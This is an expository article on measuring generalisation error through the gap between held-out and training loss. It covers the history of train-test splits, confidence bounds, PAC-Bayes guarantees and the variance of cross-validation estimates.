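# Estimating generalisation error from the gap between held-out and training loss, and where the estimate fails for deep networks

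## What the gap between held-out and training loss is meant to measure

A machine learning model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers until the function does well on a set of examples. An image classifier, for instance, starts with random parameters and, after many passes over tens of thousands of labelled photographs, sorts most of them correctly. People have already labelled those photographs, so the classifier's purpose is to sort new ones. Generalisation is how well a model does on examples it was not trained on.

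Models usually do worse on new examples than on the ones they learned from. A model trained on a few thousand photographs of cats learns some patterns that hold for cat photographs in general and others that appear only by chance in that sample. The standard way to measure the difference in performance is to keep some examples out of training and subtract the model's average loss on the training examples from its average loss on the held-out ones. Loss is a measure of how wrong a prediction is. People who train models often use this gap to decide whether to stop training or collect more data. The gap is harder to interpret for deep networks, which stack many layers of parameters and often have far more parameters than training examples.

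### The quantities and the split

The simplest loss is the zero-one loss, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so its average is the error rate. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy instead, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer. ℓ(f(x), y) denotes the loss of a model f on an input x whose right answer is y.

Theory treats the source of the examples as a probability distribution over pairs (x, y). The **population loss** is the expected loss of a fixed model on a new example from that distribution:

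R(f) = E[ ℓ(f(x), y) ]

Nobody can compute it, because nobody has the distribution, only samples from it. The **training loss** is the average over the n examples in the training set S, and the **held-out loss** is the average over the m examples in a set T that took no part in training:

R_S(f) = (1/n) × the sum of ℓ(f(x), y) over S

R_T(f) = (1/m) × the sum of ℓ(f(x), y) over T

In all three formulas f is the finished model. The running loss that software prints during training is an average over a model that is still changing, which makes it a different quantity. Two differences follow:

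true gap = R(f) − R_S(f)

measured gap = R_T(f) − R_S(f)

The gap is held-out loss minus training loss, so a positive gap means the model does worse on new examples. Ballester, Arnal Clemente and colleagues (2022) use the same pair of definitions in *Predicting the generalization gap in neural networks using topological data analysis* and call the measured gap the "empirical generalization gap". For accuracy instead of error rate, the gap is training accuracy minus test accuracy, because accuracy is one minus error.

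The measured gap minus the true gap is R_T(f) − R(f), because the training loss cancels. The measured gap therefore has exactly the same error as the held-out loss. That error is ordinary sampling error if the held-out examples are independent draws from the same distribution as the training examples (independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d.) and nobody has used them to shape the model.

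The "same distribution" condition is easy to break without noticing. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) describes a collection of handwritten digits from NIST, the US standards institute, in which two thousand Census Bureau employees wrote the training digits and five hundred high school students wrote the test digits. A gap measured on that collection would combine the effect of learning from a finite sample with the difference between the two groups of writers. The makers of MNIST, the well-known benchmark built from the NIST digits, mixed the two groups before splitting the data.

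Held-out loss is also a fair estimate only if the held-out examples played no part in choosing the model, which is the reason for splitting the data three ways. The size of the network, the length of training and many other settings are usually chosen by training several versions and keeping the one with the lowest held-out loss. That loss then tends to be slightly lower than the model's loss on new data, because the model was chosen partly for how well it happened to suit those examples. Careful researchers therefore use a **validation set** for making choices and a separate **test set** for the final report. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, in a textbook that Hardt and Recht quote, want the test set kept in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. Hardt and Recht add that this is very far from what people do, and that a two-way split is more typical.

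### A small gap and a good model

Rearranging the definition of the true gap gives

population loss = training loss + true gap

The population loss equals the training loss plus the generalisation gap, an identity Hardt and Recht call "tautological, yet important". It matters because the two terms need different tools. The training loss can be computed directly, and the question is whether an optimisation method can reduce it. The gap cannot be observed directly, and the question is statistical: how far the average loss over a sample can be from its true expectation when the training algorithm chose the model to make that average low. Classical learning theory studied the statistical question separately. It fixed a class of models and bounded the gap for all of them at once, so the bound held whichever model the optimiser returned. An engineer who then found a model in the class with low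 training loss had a guarantee on the population loss. However, a richer class makes a low training loss easier to reach but loosens the bound on the gap.

The gap is only one of the two terms that make up held-out loss, so it does not measure how well a network performs, although separating the terms leads people to treat it that way. An untrained network that sorts images into ten equally common classes does no better than guessing. It gets about 90% of both the training and the held-out images wrong, so its measured gap is close to zero. The gap is also zero under cross-entropy if the network spreads its probability evenly over the ten classes, because its loss is then ln 10, about 2.3, on any sample. *Learning Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds from Optimization* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) also uses the untrained network to warn that a small gap does not imply a small loss on new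 data.

Between two trained models the trap is less obvious. Suppose both learn from 50,000 images and face the same 10,000 held-out ones.

| Model | Training error | Held-out error | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | about 90% | about 90% | about 0 points |
| Model A | 10% | 11% | 1 point |
| Model B | 2% | 6% | 4 points |

Model B makes 600 mistakes on the held-out images and model A makes 1,100, so B is the better choice for sorting images even though its gap is four times as large. Ranking the three models from smallest gap to largest puts them in order from worst to best.

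The gap is useful for diagnosing what limits a model. Ten of A's eleven points of error are already present on the training images, so more images of the same kind would probably help little, while a larger network or longer training might help a lot (unless many of the labels are wrong, in which case 10% could be close to the lowest achievable error). Four of B's six points appear only on new images, so more data is a sensible thing to try. The gap adds nothing to an estimate of the population loss, because training loss plus the measured gap is just the held-out loss.

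Ranking models by gap agrees with ranking them by held-out error when the models have the same training error. Ballester and colleagues explicitly make a similar assumption: a lower gap indicates a better network, given that training accuracies are generally high and exceed test accuracies. This is reasonable for many deep networks, since they fit their training sets almost perfectly, but it fails for models that were stopped early or are too small for their task.

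### Two meanings of "generalisation error"

Papers define these terms differently. Tan and colleagues use "generalization error" for the population loss and "generalization gap" for the difference between population and training loss. Hardt and Recht define the generalisation gap as population loss minus training loss, and remark that others call the same quantity "generalization error" or "excess risk". *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) reverses the sign, defining "generalization error" as training loss minus population loss. So if the held-out figures for model B are accurate, its generalisation error is 6%, 4% or −4%, depending on the definition. "Excess risk" more often means how far a model's population loss lies above the lowest that any model under consideration could reach. If the best possible classifier for these images still got 5% wrong, B's excess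 risk would be one percentage point.

Authors may use any of these definitions if they state which one they mean, but a sentence quoted without its definition can mislead. The paper by Hardt, Recht and Singer is a good example, because its mathematics is sound but its abstract is easy to misread. The paper is about stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly makes small changes to the parameters to lower the loss on one example or a few. In the first sentence of the abstract, they write that models trained this way with few iterations have "vanishing generalization error". A reader who uses the term as Tan and colleagues do will conclude that a short training run gives nearly perfect predictions.

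The theorem behind the sentence shows what it really promises. For a loss that is convex (bowl-shaped in the parameters), smooth, and never steeper than some constant L, and for small enough steps, the expected gap after T steps on n examples is at most

(2L²/n) × (α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T)

where α₁, α₂ and so on are the step sizes. Each further step adds to the sum, so a shorter run has a tighter bound. Now set T to zero. The sum is empty, the bound is zero, and the model is the untrained one that gets 90% of its answers wrong. The guarantee is at its strongest for a model that has learned nothing.

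Hardt and colleagues claim that if the method fits the training data in a reasonable number of steps, the result will do well on new data. In the convex case, they also bound the population loss after several passes over the data by adding a bound on the training loss, which falls with more steps, to a bound on the gap, which rises. But they also suggested that practitioners might focus on minimising training time, and a reviewer for the machine learning conference ICML objected. The reviewer wrote that this advice was not false but not very useful either, since nothing ensured that a chosen model could reach the desired error level. The reviewer suggested reminding readers early in the paper that generalisation error and excess risk are different.

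It is safest to check how each paper defines generalisation error before comparing their figures. If a paper gives no formula, it helps to consider what value an untrained model would have. If that value is about zero, the figure is the gap between held-out and training loss.

### Where the split came from

The practice of testing on separate examples took shape in research on handwriting recognition. In 1959 Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky, at Bell Labs, designed a scanner and used it to record 1,800 characters on a 12-by-12 grid of black or white cells. Fifty people had each written the 26 capital letters and 10 digits once. Highleyman and Kamentsky tested Woody Bledsoe's recognition method on these characters and reported that they could not reproduce his results. Bledsoe asked for the data, and Highleyman mailed the punch cards to him at Sandia Labs. According to Hardt and Recht,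 Bledsoe then made what may have been the first train-test split, with 40 writers for training and the other 10 for testing. His error rate was about 60%. Chao Kong Chow, at the Burroughs Corporation, used the same cards and the same split and reduced the error rate to 41.7%.

The kind of generalisation a held-out set measures depends on what is held out, so Bledsoe's choice to split by writer mattered. If he had shuffled all 1,800 characters together, nearly every writer would have appeared in both the training and test sets, and the test error would have estimated how well the machine read new characters from writers it had already seen, which is an easier task.

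Highleyman's *The Design and Analysis of Pattern Recognition Experiments* (1962) described the two steps most researchers then followed: design the machine on one set of sample patterns, then test it on a different set and take the proportion of errors as the estimate of its error probability. Highleyman analysed how good that estimate was and how it improved with sample size. The procedure estimated the population loss directly, without using the error on the design patterns. Highleyman also found that, when a sample of fixed size is divided, the test set should never be smaller than the design set and should sometimes be much larger. Later practice has mostly ignored this advice; the usual version of MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images.

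A shared split like the one that let Chow compare results with Bledsoe was unusual. Mendon-Plasek (2020), in *Mechanized Significance and Machine Learning*, a history of the field's early decades, describes laboratories that each gathered and digitised their own characters and then reported error rates that could not be compared. John Munson's group at the Stanford Research Institute trained a reader for handwritten program code on twelve writers, tested it on four others, and got 80% right. Munson doubted that this figure could be compared with other groups' results, because the results depended on how each group had prepared its data. Still, the principle of using separate samples had become established. By 1973, the textbook by Richard Duda and Peter Hart, who had both worked with Munson on Highleyman's characters, described "testing on the training data" as a mistake of the early years.

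Shared test sets spread in the late 1980s as much for reasons of money and convenience as for statistical ones. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had grown wary of artificial intelligence projects that promised too much. Its programme manager Charles Wayne made funding for speech recognition depend on scores on common data, which the standards institute curated. In 1988 the programme released the first prototype of TIMIT, a collection of recorded sentences from 630 speakers, on CD-ROM. The finished collection came already divided into training and test data. David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, wanted to compare methods on the same tasks and found it "ridiculous" that nobody offered the datasets in one place. In 1987 he put a collection online for anyone to download, and it became the UCI Machine Learning Repository.

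Rankings on shared test data have since become the main way of judging new methods in machine learning; *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes them as the field's "iron rule". In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) calls this approach "one simple trick": split the data, allow anything on the training part, and rank the models on the test part. The ranking uses only held-out loss, as Highleyman's procedure did. Training loss is used to find out how much of a model's score comes from having seen the examples before.

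## What statistical theory guarantees about the estimate

The measured gap differs from the true gap by exactly as much as the held-out loss differs from the population loss, so a guarantee about the held-out loss also applies to the gap. Statistical theory provides such a guarantee under four assumptions.

The held-out examples must be independent of the model, meaning that they influenced neither its parameters nor its design. We can then treat the finished model as a fixed function and the held-out examples as fresh draws.

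The held-out examples must also come from the distribution of interest, because the held-out loss estimates the population loss for whichever distribution they came from. The training distribution matters only when the training loss is subtracted from the held-out loss, as with the NIST digits, where the training and held-out examples came from different groups of writers.

The guarantee holds only if a researcher uses the held-out set once, on a model chosen beforehand, because changing a model in response to its score makes the next model depend on the held-out examples. When researchers do this many times, the error it adds to the estimate depends on how they search for better models, and can be large in the worst case.

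Finally, both losses must use the same function. Training software often minimises cross-entropy plus a penalty on large parameters. Subtracting that total from the plain cross-entropy on held-out data makes the gap too small by the size of the penalty.

The proof that the held-out loss is unbiased takes a few lines. Hold the training set and the random choices of the training run fixed, so that f is one particular function. Each of the m held-out examples is a draw from the population that has nothing to do with f, so its expected loss is R(f), by the definition of population loss. The expectation of an average is the average of the expectations:

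E[ R_T(f) ] = (1/m) × ( R(f) + R(f) + … + R(f) ) = R(f)

The training loss R_S(f) is a plain number once training has ended, and subtracting it from both sides gives

E[ R_T(f) − R_S(f) ] = R(f) − R_S(f)

The measured gap therefore equals the true gap on average. The argument does not depend on the number of parameters, the training method, or whether the model fitted its training set perfectly, so the held-out method carried over from Highleyman's punch cards to deep networks without new theory.

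Anyone can compute the training loss of a finished model exactly, so all the sampling error in the measured gap comes from the held-out sample. (Training again on other data, or with another random seed, would produce a different model with a different true gap. That variation is a separate matter, and cross-validation and repeated runs are the tools for it.)

### Why the training loss is biased

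The proof's first step fails for the training loss because f depends on the training examples. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the extreme case of a program that stores every training image with its label and looks the label up. The program has zero training error but can only guess on new images.

Least squares allows an exact calculation of the bias. Suppose each label is a weighted sum of p Gaussian inputs plus random noise with variance 1. Least squares picks the p weights that minimise the squared error on n = 100 training examples. Because of the noise, even the true weights would have an expected squared error of 1 on new data.

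The 100 noise values form a vector with an expected squared length of 100. With p adjustable weights, the fit can absorb whatever part of that vector lies in a p-dimensional space, and that part has an expected squared length of p. The expected training error is therefore

1 − p/n

The absorbed noise does not disappear. It ends up in the weights, where it causes extra error on new inputs. For Gaussian inputs the average of this extra error works out at p/(n − p − 1), so the expected error on new data is

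1 + p/(n − p − 1)

| Parameters | Training error | Error on new labels at the same inputs | Error on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 1.90 | 11.0 |

With 10 parameters the training error is about 0.2 too low. With 90 it looks nine times better, while the error on new examples is about ten times worse. (The formula holds only up to 98 parameters. Far beyond 100 the error can fall again, a pattern known as double descent.)

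The third column of the table belongs to an older way of correcting the bias. The statistician Bradley Efron used the word "optimism" for the amount by which training error understates the error on new labels at the same inputs. For squared error it has a simple form. Write yᵢ for the training label, μᵢ for its true mean, σ² for the noise variance and ŷᵢ for the model's prediction. On a fresh label the expected error is σ² + E(ŷᵢ − μᵢ)². On the training label it is the same sum minus 2 Cov(ŷᵢ, yᵢ), because the prediction has moved towards the label. So

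optimism = (2/n) × the sum of Cov(ŷᵢ, yᵢ) over the training examples

The more a model's predictions follow the particular labels it was trained on, the more its training error understates its prediction error. For least squares with p parameters, the covariances between the labels and their fitted values add up to pσ², so the optimism is 2pσ²/n. With σ² = 1 and n = 100, that is 0.2 for 10 parameters and 1.8 for 90. Covariance penalties, such as Mallows's Cp, estimate the optimism and add it to the training error, so they need no held-out data.

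Covariance penalties require the noise variance, which nobody knows for a collection of photographs, and they estimate the error at the training inputs, which can be far from the error at new ones. In the table, the two errors are 1.10 and 1.11 with 10 parameters, but 1.90 and 11 with 90. The penalty is no use for models that interpolate. If every prediction equals its training label, each covariance is σ², the training error is zero and the corrected estimate is 2σ², however well or badly the model does on new inputs.

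### How large the sampling error is

Under the zero-one loss, each held-out example is like a toss of a biased coin that lands on "wrong" with probability R(f). The variance of one toss is R(f) × (1 − R(f)), and the standard deviation of the average over m tosses is the square root of that variance divided by m. A model with 5% error on 10,000 held-out examples has a standard error of

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 10,000) = 0.22 percentage points

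For large samples, the average held-out error is close to normally distributed, so 1.96 standard errors on either side give a 95% interval. For a measured error of 5%, the margin is ±0.43 points on 10,000 examples and ±0.96 points on 2,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples. The size of the population doesn't affect the margin.

The normal approximation is only exact in the limit. Hoeffding's inequality holds at every sample size, for any independent draws whose values lie between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the held-out average lies within

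√( ln(2/δ) / (2m) )

of the population value. At 95% confidence this comes to ±1.36 points on 10,000 examples and ±3.04 points on 2,000. Gerchinovitz, in *Fondements théoriques du deep learning*, a set of lecture slides, describes the use of such an interval as a bet that the one observed sample is not among the fraction δ of misleading ones.

Hoeffding's margin is three times the normal one here mainly because it depends only on the range of the values, so it has to hold even for an error rate of 50%, where the variance is largest. Inequalities that use the variance give margins much closer to the normal one. Kawaguchi, Kaelbling and Bengio (2017) prove one in *Generalization in Deep Learning*. Applied in both directions to a single model whose true error rate is 5%, it gives a margin of about ±0.62 points on 10,000 examples.

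The normal interval is unreliable at very low error rates. If a model makes no mistakes on 10,000 examples, its estimated variance is zero, so the interval has no width. Direct calculation gives a more useful upper limit. The highest true error rate that would still leave a 5% chance of getting all 10,000 examples right is about 0.03%, or roughly 3/m for m examples. Hardt and Recht describe the same two regimes for fixed predictors, with the error of the estimate shrinking as 1/√m when the loss is large and as 1/m when it is close to zero.

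These margins apply unchanged to the gap, so a small gap between two large losses is hard to measure. Model A in the earlier table had 10% training error and 11% held-out error on 10,000 images. Its gap is 1 point, but the margin depends on the 11% held-out error, so it is ±0.61 points, and the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.6 points. Model B's gap of 4 points has a margin of ±0.47.

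All of this assumes that the held-out examples are independent of each other, an assumption the proof of unbiasedness did not need. Bledsoe's early test used 360 characters, 36 from each of ten writers, and had an error rate of about 60%. If the mistakes were unrelated, the normal margin would be about ±5 points. If some people's handwriting is much harder to read than others', the margin is wider. In the extreme case, where the machine reads either all or none of each writer's characters correctly, the sample is effectively ten writers and the margin is about ±30 points. The same problem arises with several scans from one patient or many frames from one video.

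### Cross-entropy has no upper limit

Hoeffding's inequality requires the loss to have a known, bounded range, but cross-entropy grows without limit as the probability given to the right answer approaches zero. Much of the theory avoids this problem by assuming a bounded loss. For example, Princeton University's *Basics of generalization theory*, a chapter of lecture notes, takes the loss to lie between 0 and 1 throughout.

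A few examples can strongly affect the average loss. Suppose a classifier has a loss of 0.02 on 999 images in every 1,000 and a loss of 15 on the remaining one, where it gives the true class a probability of about three in ten million. The population loss is 0.035. A held-out set of 10,000 images will contain about ten of the bad ones, which contribute 43% of the total loss. By chance the set might contain four or seventeen, and the held-out loss would then be 0.026 or 0.045. The error rate would be 0.04% or 0.17%, both very low by the usual standards.

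Raising every probability below one in ten million to that value restores a bounded range, with a maximum loss of about 16. But Hoeffding's margin grows in proportion to the range, so on 10,000 examples it becomes ±0.22, about six times the loss being estimated. In practice, people estimate the standard error from the held-out losses, which in this example gives 0.035 ± 0.009. This works if the held-out set contains enough of the rare bad cases to show how variable the loss is. If it contains none, the estimated loss and its margin are both too small, and the problem cannot be detected from the data. Hardt and Recht caution that when values are "effectively unbounded", the number of samples needed for a precise estimate may be impractical.

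### Comparing two models on the same examples

Researchers want to compare two models more often than they want to know how good a single model is. Suppose two classifiers have 5% and 6% error on the same 10,000 images. Treating the two results as independent and adding their variances gives a difference of 1 percentage point, with a 95% interval of ±0.63 points.

The results are not independent, since an unreadable image is hard for both models. Say both are wrong on 400 images, the weaker model alone is wrong on 200, and the stronger alone is wrong on 100. The 400 shared mistakes and the 9,300 shared successes cancel out of the difference, and only the 300 images on which exactly one model fails remain. Score each image +1 if only the weaker model fails, −1 if only the stronger one does, and 0 otherwise. The average score is 0.01, its variance is 0.03 − 0.01², and the 95% margin is

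1.96 × √(0.0299 / 10,000) = 0.34 points

Pairing the results nearly halves the margin without requiring more test data. On 10,000 images, either margin would be small enough to show which model is stronger. If the proportions were the same on 2,000 images, the paired margin would be ±0.76 points and the independent one ±1.41, so only the paired comparison could tell the models apart. The difference between two measured gaps has the same margins, because the training losses are exact.

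Measuring how much two models' mistakes overlap requires each model's result on each image, but published papers often give only the two error rates. Dive into Deep Learning remarks that thousands of papers a year celebrate improvements of one point or less, on benchmarks whose test sets often have about 10,000 examples. Whether that is reasonable depends on how much the mistakes overlap and how low the error rates are. The margin of error also applies only to the two trained networks, so it doesn't show whether the better one came from a better method or a luckier random seed.

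### Bounds from the training data alone

Holding out labelled examples leaves fewer for training, so it would be convenient to estimate test error without them. *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (2026) credits Gastpar and colleagues with the general question of when the training sample alone is enough to estimate a classifier's test error. The classical answer is that the training error is a good estimate if the class of possible models is simple enough.

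The usual route is to bound the gap for the whole class, which theorists call uniform convergence. The simplest version needs only Hoeffding's inequality. For one fixed model, the chance that the training error is off by more than t is at most 2 exp(−2nt²). If the class contains |F| models, the chance that any of them is off by that much is at most |F| times as large. Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives

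t = √( (ln |F| + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) )

If a network has a million parameters, each stored as a 32-bit number, there are at most 2 to the power 32 million such networks, so ln |F| is about 22 million. With 50,000 training images, t is about 15, which makes the bound vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing t to 0.01 would take about 110 billion images.

Finer measures replace the count of models. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the largest number of points that a class of models can label in every possible way (three for straight lines in a plane). Rademacher complexity measures how well the class can match random labels on the actual sample. Deep networks have high values of both, because they can fit random labels on large samples. Dive into Deep Learning estimates that such guarantees would require perhaps trillions of examples for tasks on which networks do well with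 thousands.

The same logarithm is harmless when it applies to a held-out set. Kawaguchi and colleagues consider a billion candidate models, all scored on 10,000 validation examples. The logarithm of a billion is about 21, a million times smaller than 22 million. With 90% confidence, all of them have a population error at most 6.94 points above their validation error, and this falls to 0.49 points for losses with low variance. The lower figure assumes a variance that corresponds to an error rate of about 0.25%. For models with 5% error, the same formula gives about 1.6 points. The candidates may depend on the training data in any way, but must not depend on the validation data. If the search uses validation scores, the count has to include every model it might have visited.

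Training-based bounds are looser mostly because they have to cover every model that training could have returned, while a held-out bound covers only the ones it did return. Kawaguchi and colleagues point out that the data distribution, the training set and the final model completely determine the gap itself. Once those are fixed, the gap doesn't depend on the class the model came from or on how the algorithm would have behaved on other data. Theorists include these in their bounds because they want statements that hold across many distributions, including ones far less orderly than that of photographs. Kawaguchi and colleagues also prove that linear models with more parameters than examples can have near-zero training and test errors with arbitrarily large parameters. A bound that grows with the size of the parameters can therefore be enormous for a model that predicts almost perfectly.

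PAC-Bayes bounds come closer. They apply to a distribution over networks instead of a single one. The researcher fixes a "prior" distribution P before seeing the data and afterwards chooses a "posterior" Q, for instance the trained weights plus some random noise. In a standard form, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average population loss under Q exceeds the average training loss by at most

√( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) )

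KL(Q‖P) replaces ln |F| and measures how far the posterior Q has moved from the prior P. If many nearby settings of the weights do about equally well, Q can be broad and KL(Q‖P) small, even for a network with millions of parameters. The bound applies to a network drawn at random from Q, and extending it to the one trained network takes an extra step.

*Bound to Disagree* (2026) takes that step by certifying a stand-in that is easier to analyse and setting part of the training data aside to measure how often the stand-in and the real network disagree. It compares the result with older bounds on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The figures are upper limits on the error rate at 99% confidence:

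| Type of bound | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Based on the size of the parameters | 3 × 10⁸ % | 4 × 10²¹ % |
| Based on a partition of the data space | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| Through a PAC-Bayes stand-in | 4.8% | 28.1% |

Guessing among ten equally common classes gives 90% error, so only the PAC-Bayes row is informative. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (October 2026) reported a bound that does not depend on the number of parameters, and tested it on MNIST with six models of up to 4.2 million parameters. For the deep convolutional networks, the bound guarantees an error of at most 8.8% to 9.4% with 95% confidence. These networks had an error of 0.8% to 1.0% on the 10,000 test images. Even a crude method, Hoeffding's inequality, guarantees an error of at most about 2.2% from the same test images at the same confidence.

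The best training-based bounds are now real guarantees, but they are still several times looser than the bound from a held-out set of ordinary size. They cannot replace the measured gap, and an upper limit of 9% does not help in choosing between networks whose error is 1%. Their advantages are that all the labelled data can go into training, and that a bound can give a reason to expect good performance before anyone has tested the model. Stability bounds like the one by Hardt, Recht and Singer link the gap to something an engineer controls, such as the number of steps. *Block-Sample MAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds* (2026) describes held-out testing as common practice with "many limitations" and presents PAC-Bayes as a way to reason from the training loss instead. The two approaches overlap, however. *Bound to Disagree* keeps part of the data out of training. *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026)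 finds that the strongest numerical guarantees have come mostly from PAC-Bayes and compression, but bases its own guarantee partly on held-out error.

### One sample, many possible distributions

Qi (2026), in *Conjugate Learning Theory*, has a more basic objection to the held-out method. Qi argues that because many distributions could have produced any given finite sample, the "true generalization error" has no unique value. The held-out method assumes that the test distribution is the true one. Qi thinks this assumption often fails in practice, and that its failure explains why models that do well in the laboratory do worse in use.

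A held-out sample can give an accurate estimate of the population loss even though it leaves the distribution almost entirely undetermined, because the loss is a single average under that distribution. Hoeffding's inequality holds for every distribution, as long as the held-out examples are independent draws from it. Suppose a model makes 500 mistakes on 10,000 examples. Under any distribution where its error rate is 7% or more, the chance of so few mistakes is at most e⁻⁸, about one in 3,000. The sample therefore fixes the error rate to within a percentage point or two.

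Qi proposes monitoring quantities from a new bound as a supplement, arguing that they depend only on the model and the training data. For classification, the bound on the gap is the largest loss the network could incur, minus the uncertainty that remains about the training labels given the inputs, minus the information about the labels that the network discards. In an ordinary image collection no picture appears twice with different labels, so the remaining uncertainty is zero. A network that gives each training image a different output also discards nothing. The bound then reduces to the largest possible loss, which the gap can never exceed anyway, so the held-out loss is much more informative. Computing the bound would also require the lowest probability that the network gives any label on any possible input, and the training set covers only some of those inputs. Most of the paper's experiments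 concern how networks train, and they do not test whether this bound is tight.

The objection is stronger against the assumption of independent draws from one distribution. Raginsky and Recht argue in *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization* (2026) that nobody can verify this assumption "even in principle", since the infinite population is a theoretical construct. A researcher can make the assumption true in one situation, when the population is a finite list of files and a random number generator picks the test set from it. Suppose a hospital has 200,000 scans, trains a model on 50,000 of them, and tests it on 2,000 picked this way from the other 150,000. Hoeffding's inequality also holds for draws without replacement, so the test error is within 3.04 points of the model's error on all 150,000 scans, with 95% confidence and no assumption about where the scans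 come from.

For new data that cannot be sampled at random, such as next year's scans, Raginsky and Recht start without probability and bound the loss on the new data by the loss on the old data plus a term for how dissimilar the two samples are. One of the methods they analyse chooses the smoothest function that passes exactly through every training point, meaning the one with the smallest norm (a measure of size). Its squared error on a new sample is at most the product of two quantities. The first is the square of how much a function of fixed norm can vary on the new inputs while staying at zero on all the training inputs. The second is the increase in the squared norm when the function has to fit both samples. Averaging over random draws afterwards recovers familiar statistical bounds. Without that step, computing the bound requires the new inputs and their labels, which are enough to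 measure the loss directly.

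## Repeated training and resampling: how much the estimate varies

Hoeffding's inequality and the normal interval apply to one trained network. Retraining on a new sample or with a new random seed (the number that determines the initial parameters and the order of the examples) produces a different network. A held-out measurement can be used to judge either a particular network or the method that trained it. A hospital that wants to install a network needs to know how good that network is, while a researcher who recommends a training method needs to know how good its networks are on average over training sets and seeds.

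Let R̄ be that average. The held-out loss of a single network misses it by

R_T(f) − R̄ = ( R_T(f) − R(f) ) + ( R(f) − R̄ )

R_T(f) − R(f) is the sampling error of the held-out set, and R(f) − R̄ is the deviation of one training run from the average over runs. More held-out examples reduce only the sampling error, and the variation between runs can't be estimated from a single run. Suppose a network has 5% error on 10,000 images, with a standard error of 0.22 points. If the population error of retrained networks has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, then the standard error of the 5% as an estimate of R̄ is √(0.22² + 0.5²) = 0.55 points. The measured gap varies in the same way around its own average over runs.

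### What cross-validation estimates

Cross-validation takes repeated measurements from one dataset. The researcher divides the n examples at random into K equal folds, often ten, and trains K models, each on all the folds but one. Each model makes predictions for the fold it has not seen, so every example gets one held-out loss. The average of these losses is the cross-validation estimate. Usually the researcher then trains a final model on all n examples and reports the estimate as that model's error.

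Cross-validation never tests the final model on held-out examples. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022), in *Cross-validation*, proved that for least squares the estimate is independent of the final model's population loss once the inputs are fixed. They assume that the labels are a linear function of the inputs plus Gaussian noise, which makes the fitted weights independent of the residuals, the differences between the labels and the fitted values. The population loss depends on the labels only through the weights. The cross-validation estimate depends on them only through the residuals, because adding a linear function of the inputs to the labels shifts each held-out prediction by the same amount as its label and leaves the errors unchanged. Cross-validation on a second set of labels for the same inputs would therefore be just as informative about the model trained on the first set.

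The estimate tracks the average error over training sets. When the number of parameters is a sizeable fraction of n, a particular model's error differs from that average by an amount comparable to the estimate's own sampling error, so the distinction matters. It matters less with few parameters and many examples.

The theorem also covers Mallows's Cp, the bootstrap, and a single split followed by retraining on all the data. It is consistent with the proof that held-out loss is unbiased, because that proof concerns the network tested on the held-out examples. Deep learning researchers usually keep that network instead of retraining. Bates and colleagues proved their result only for least squares without regularisation. In their simulations of logistic regression, the estimate had a small positive correlation with the final model's error, and with regularisation the correlation was again weak.

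### Correlated folds and narrow intervals

The usual confidence interval for a cross-validation estimate treats the n held-out losses as independent and divides their standard deviation by √n. Bates and colleagues tested it on simulated data with 90 examples and 1,000 features, only four of which mattered. They fitted a logistic regression with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. The intervals missed the true error 31% of the time instead of the intended 10%, and needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to reach 10%.

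The held-out losses are correlated. Those in one fold all come from the same model, so an unlucky model raises them together. Those in different folds come from models with mostly the same training data (with ten folds, any two models share eight of their nine training folds), and each example helps to train the models that predict the examples in other folds. Let a₁ be the variance of one loss, a₂ the covariance of two losses in the same fold, and a₃ the covariance of two losses in different folds. The variance of the average is

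a₁/n + ((n/K − 1)/n) × a₂ + ((n − n/K)/n) × a₃

The usual interval keeps only the a₁/n term. The multipliers of a₂ and a₃ add up to almost 1, so even tiny covariances matter. In the simulation, the true variance was 2.65 times the usual estimate. If a₂ and a₃ were equal, a correlation of less than 0.02 between losses would produce that ratio. Yoshua Bengio and Yves Grandvalet proved in 2004 that this variance can't be estimated without bias from a single run of cross-validation.

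Nested cross-validation, the remedy Bates and colleagues propose, checks the estimate against data it has not used. It sets one fold aside, runs cross-validation on the rest, and also trains a model on all of the rest and measures its average loss on the set-aside fold. The difference between the two results combines the error of the cross-validation estimate with the sampling error of the set-aside fold. The sampling error is the ordinary kind, which the variance of the losses in that fold gives directly, so subtraction isolates the rest:

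E(CV estimate − true error)² = E(CV estimate − set-aside loss)² − E(set-aside loss − true error)²

Averaging over every fold and many random splits of the data gives a usable estimate. The table shows how often 90% intervals missed the final model's error in four simulations. They should miss it 10% of the time.

| Simulation | Cross-validation | Nested cross-validation | One 80/20 split, then retraining | Nested width ÷ usual width |
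|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 100 examples, 20 features | 18% | 8% | 13% | 1.23 |
| Sparse logistic regression, 90 examples, 1,000 correlated features | 30% | 13% | 19% | 1.80 |
| Sparse linear regression, 50 examples, 500 features | 22% | 12% | 22% | 1.27 |
| Sparse linear regression, 100 examples, 500 features | 27% | 5% | 15% | 1.89 |

Nested cross-validation is much closer to 10%, although it is sometimes too cautious. The single split does worse even though its intervals are more than twice as wide as the usual ones, partly because 20% of 50 examples is only ten. The main obstacle to nested cross-validation is the computation it needs. Bates and colleagues used ten folds and 200 random divisions, and their algorithm trains 100 models per division, or 20,000 in all. That is feasible for a regression on 90 examples but not for a large network.

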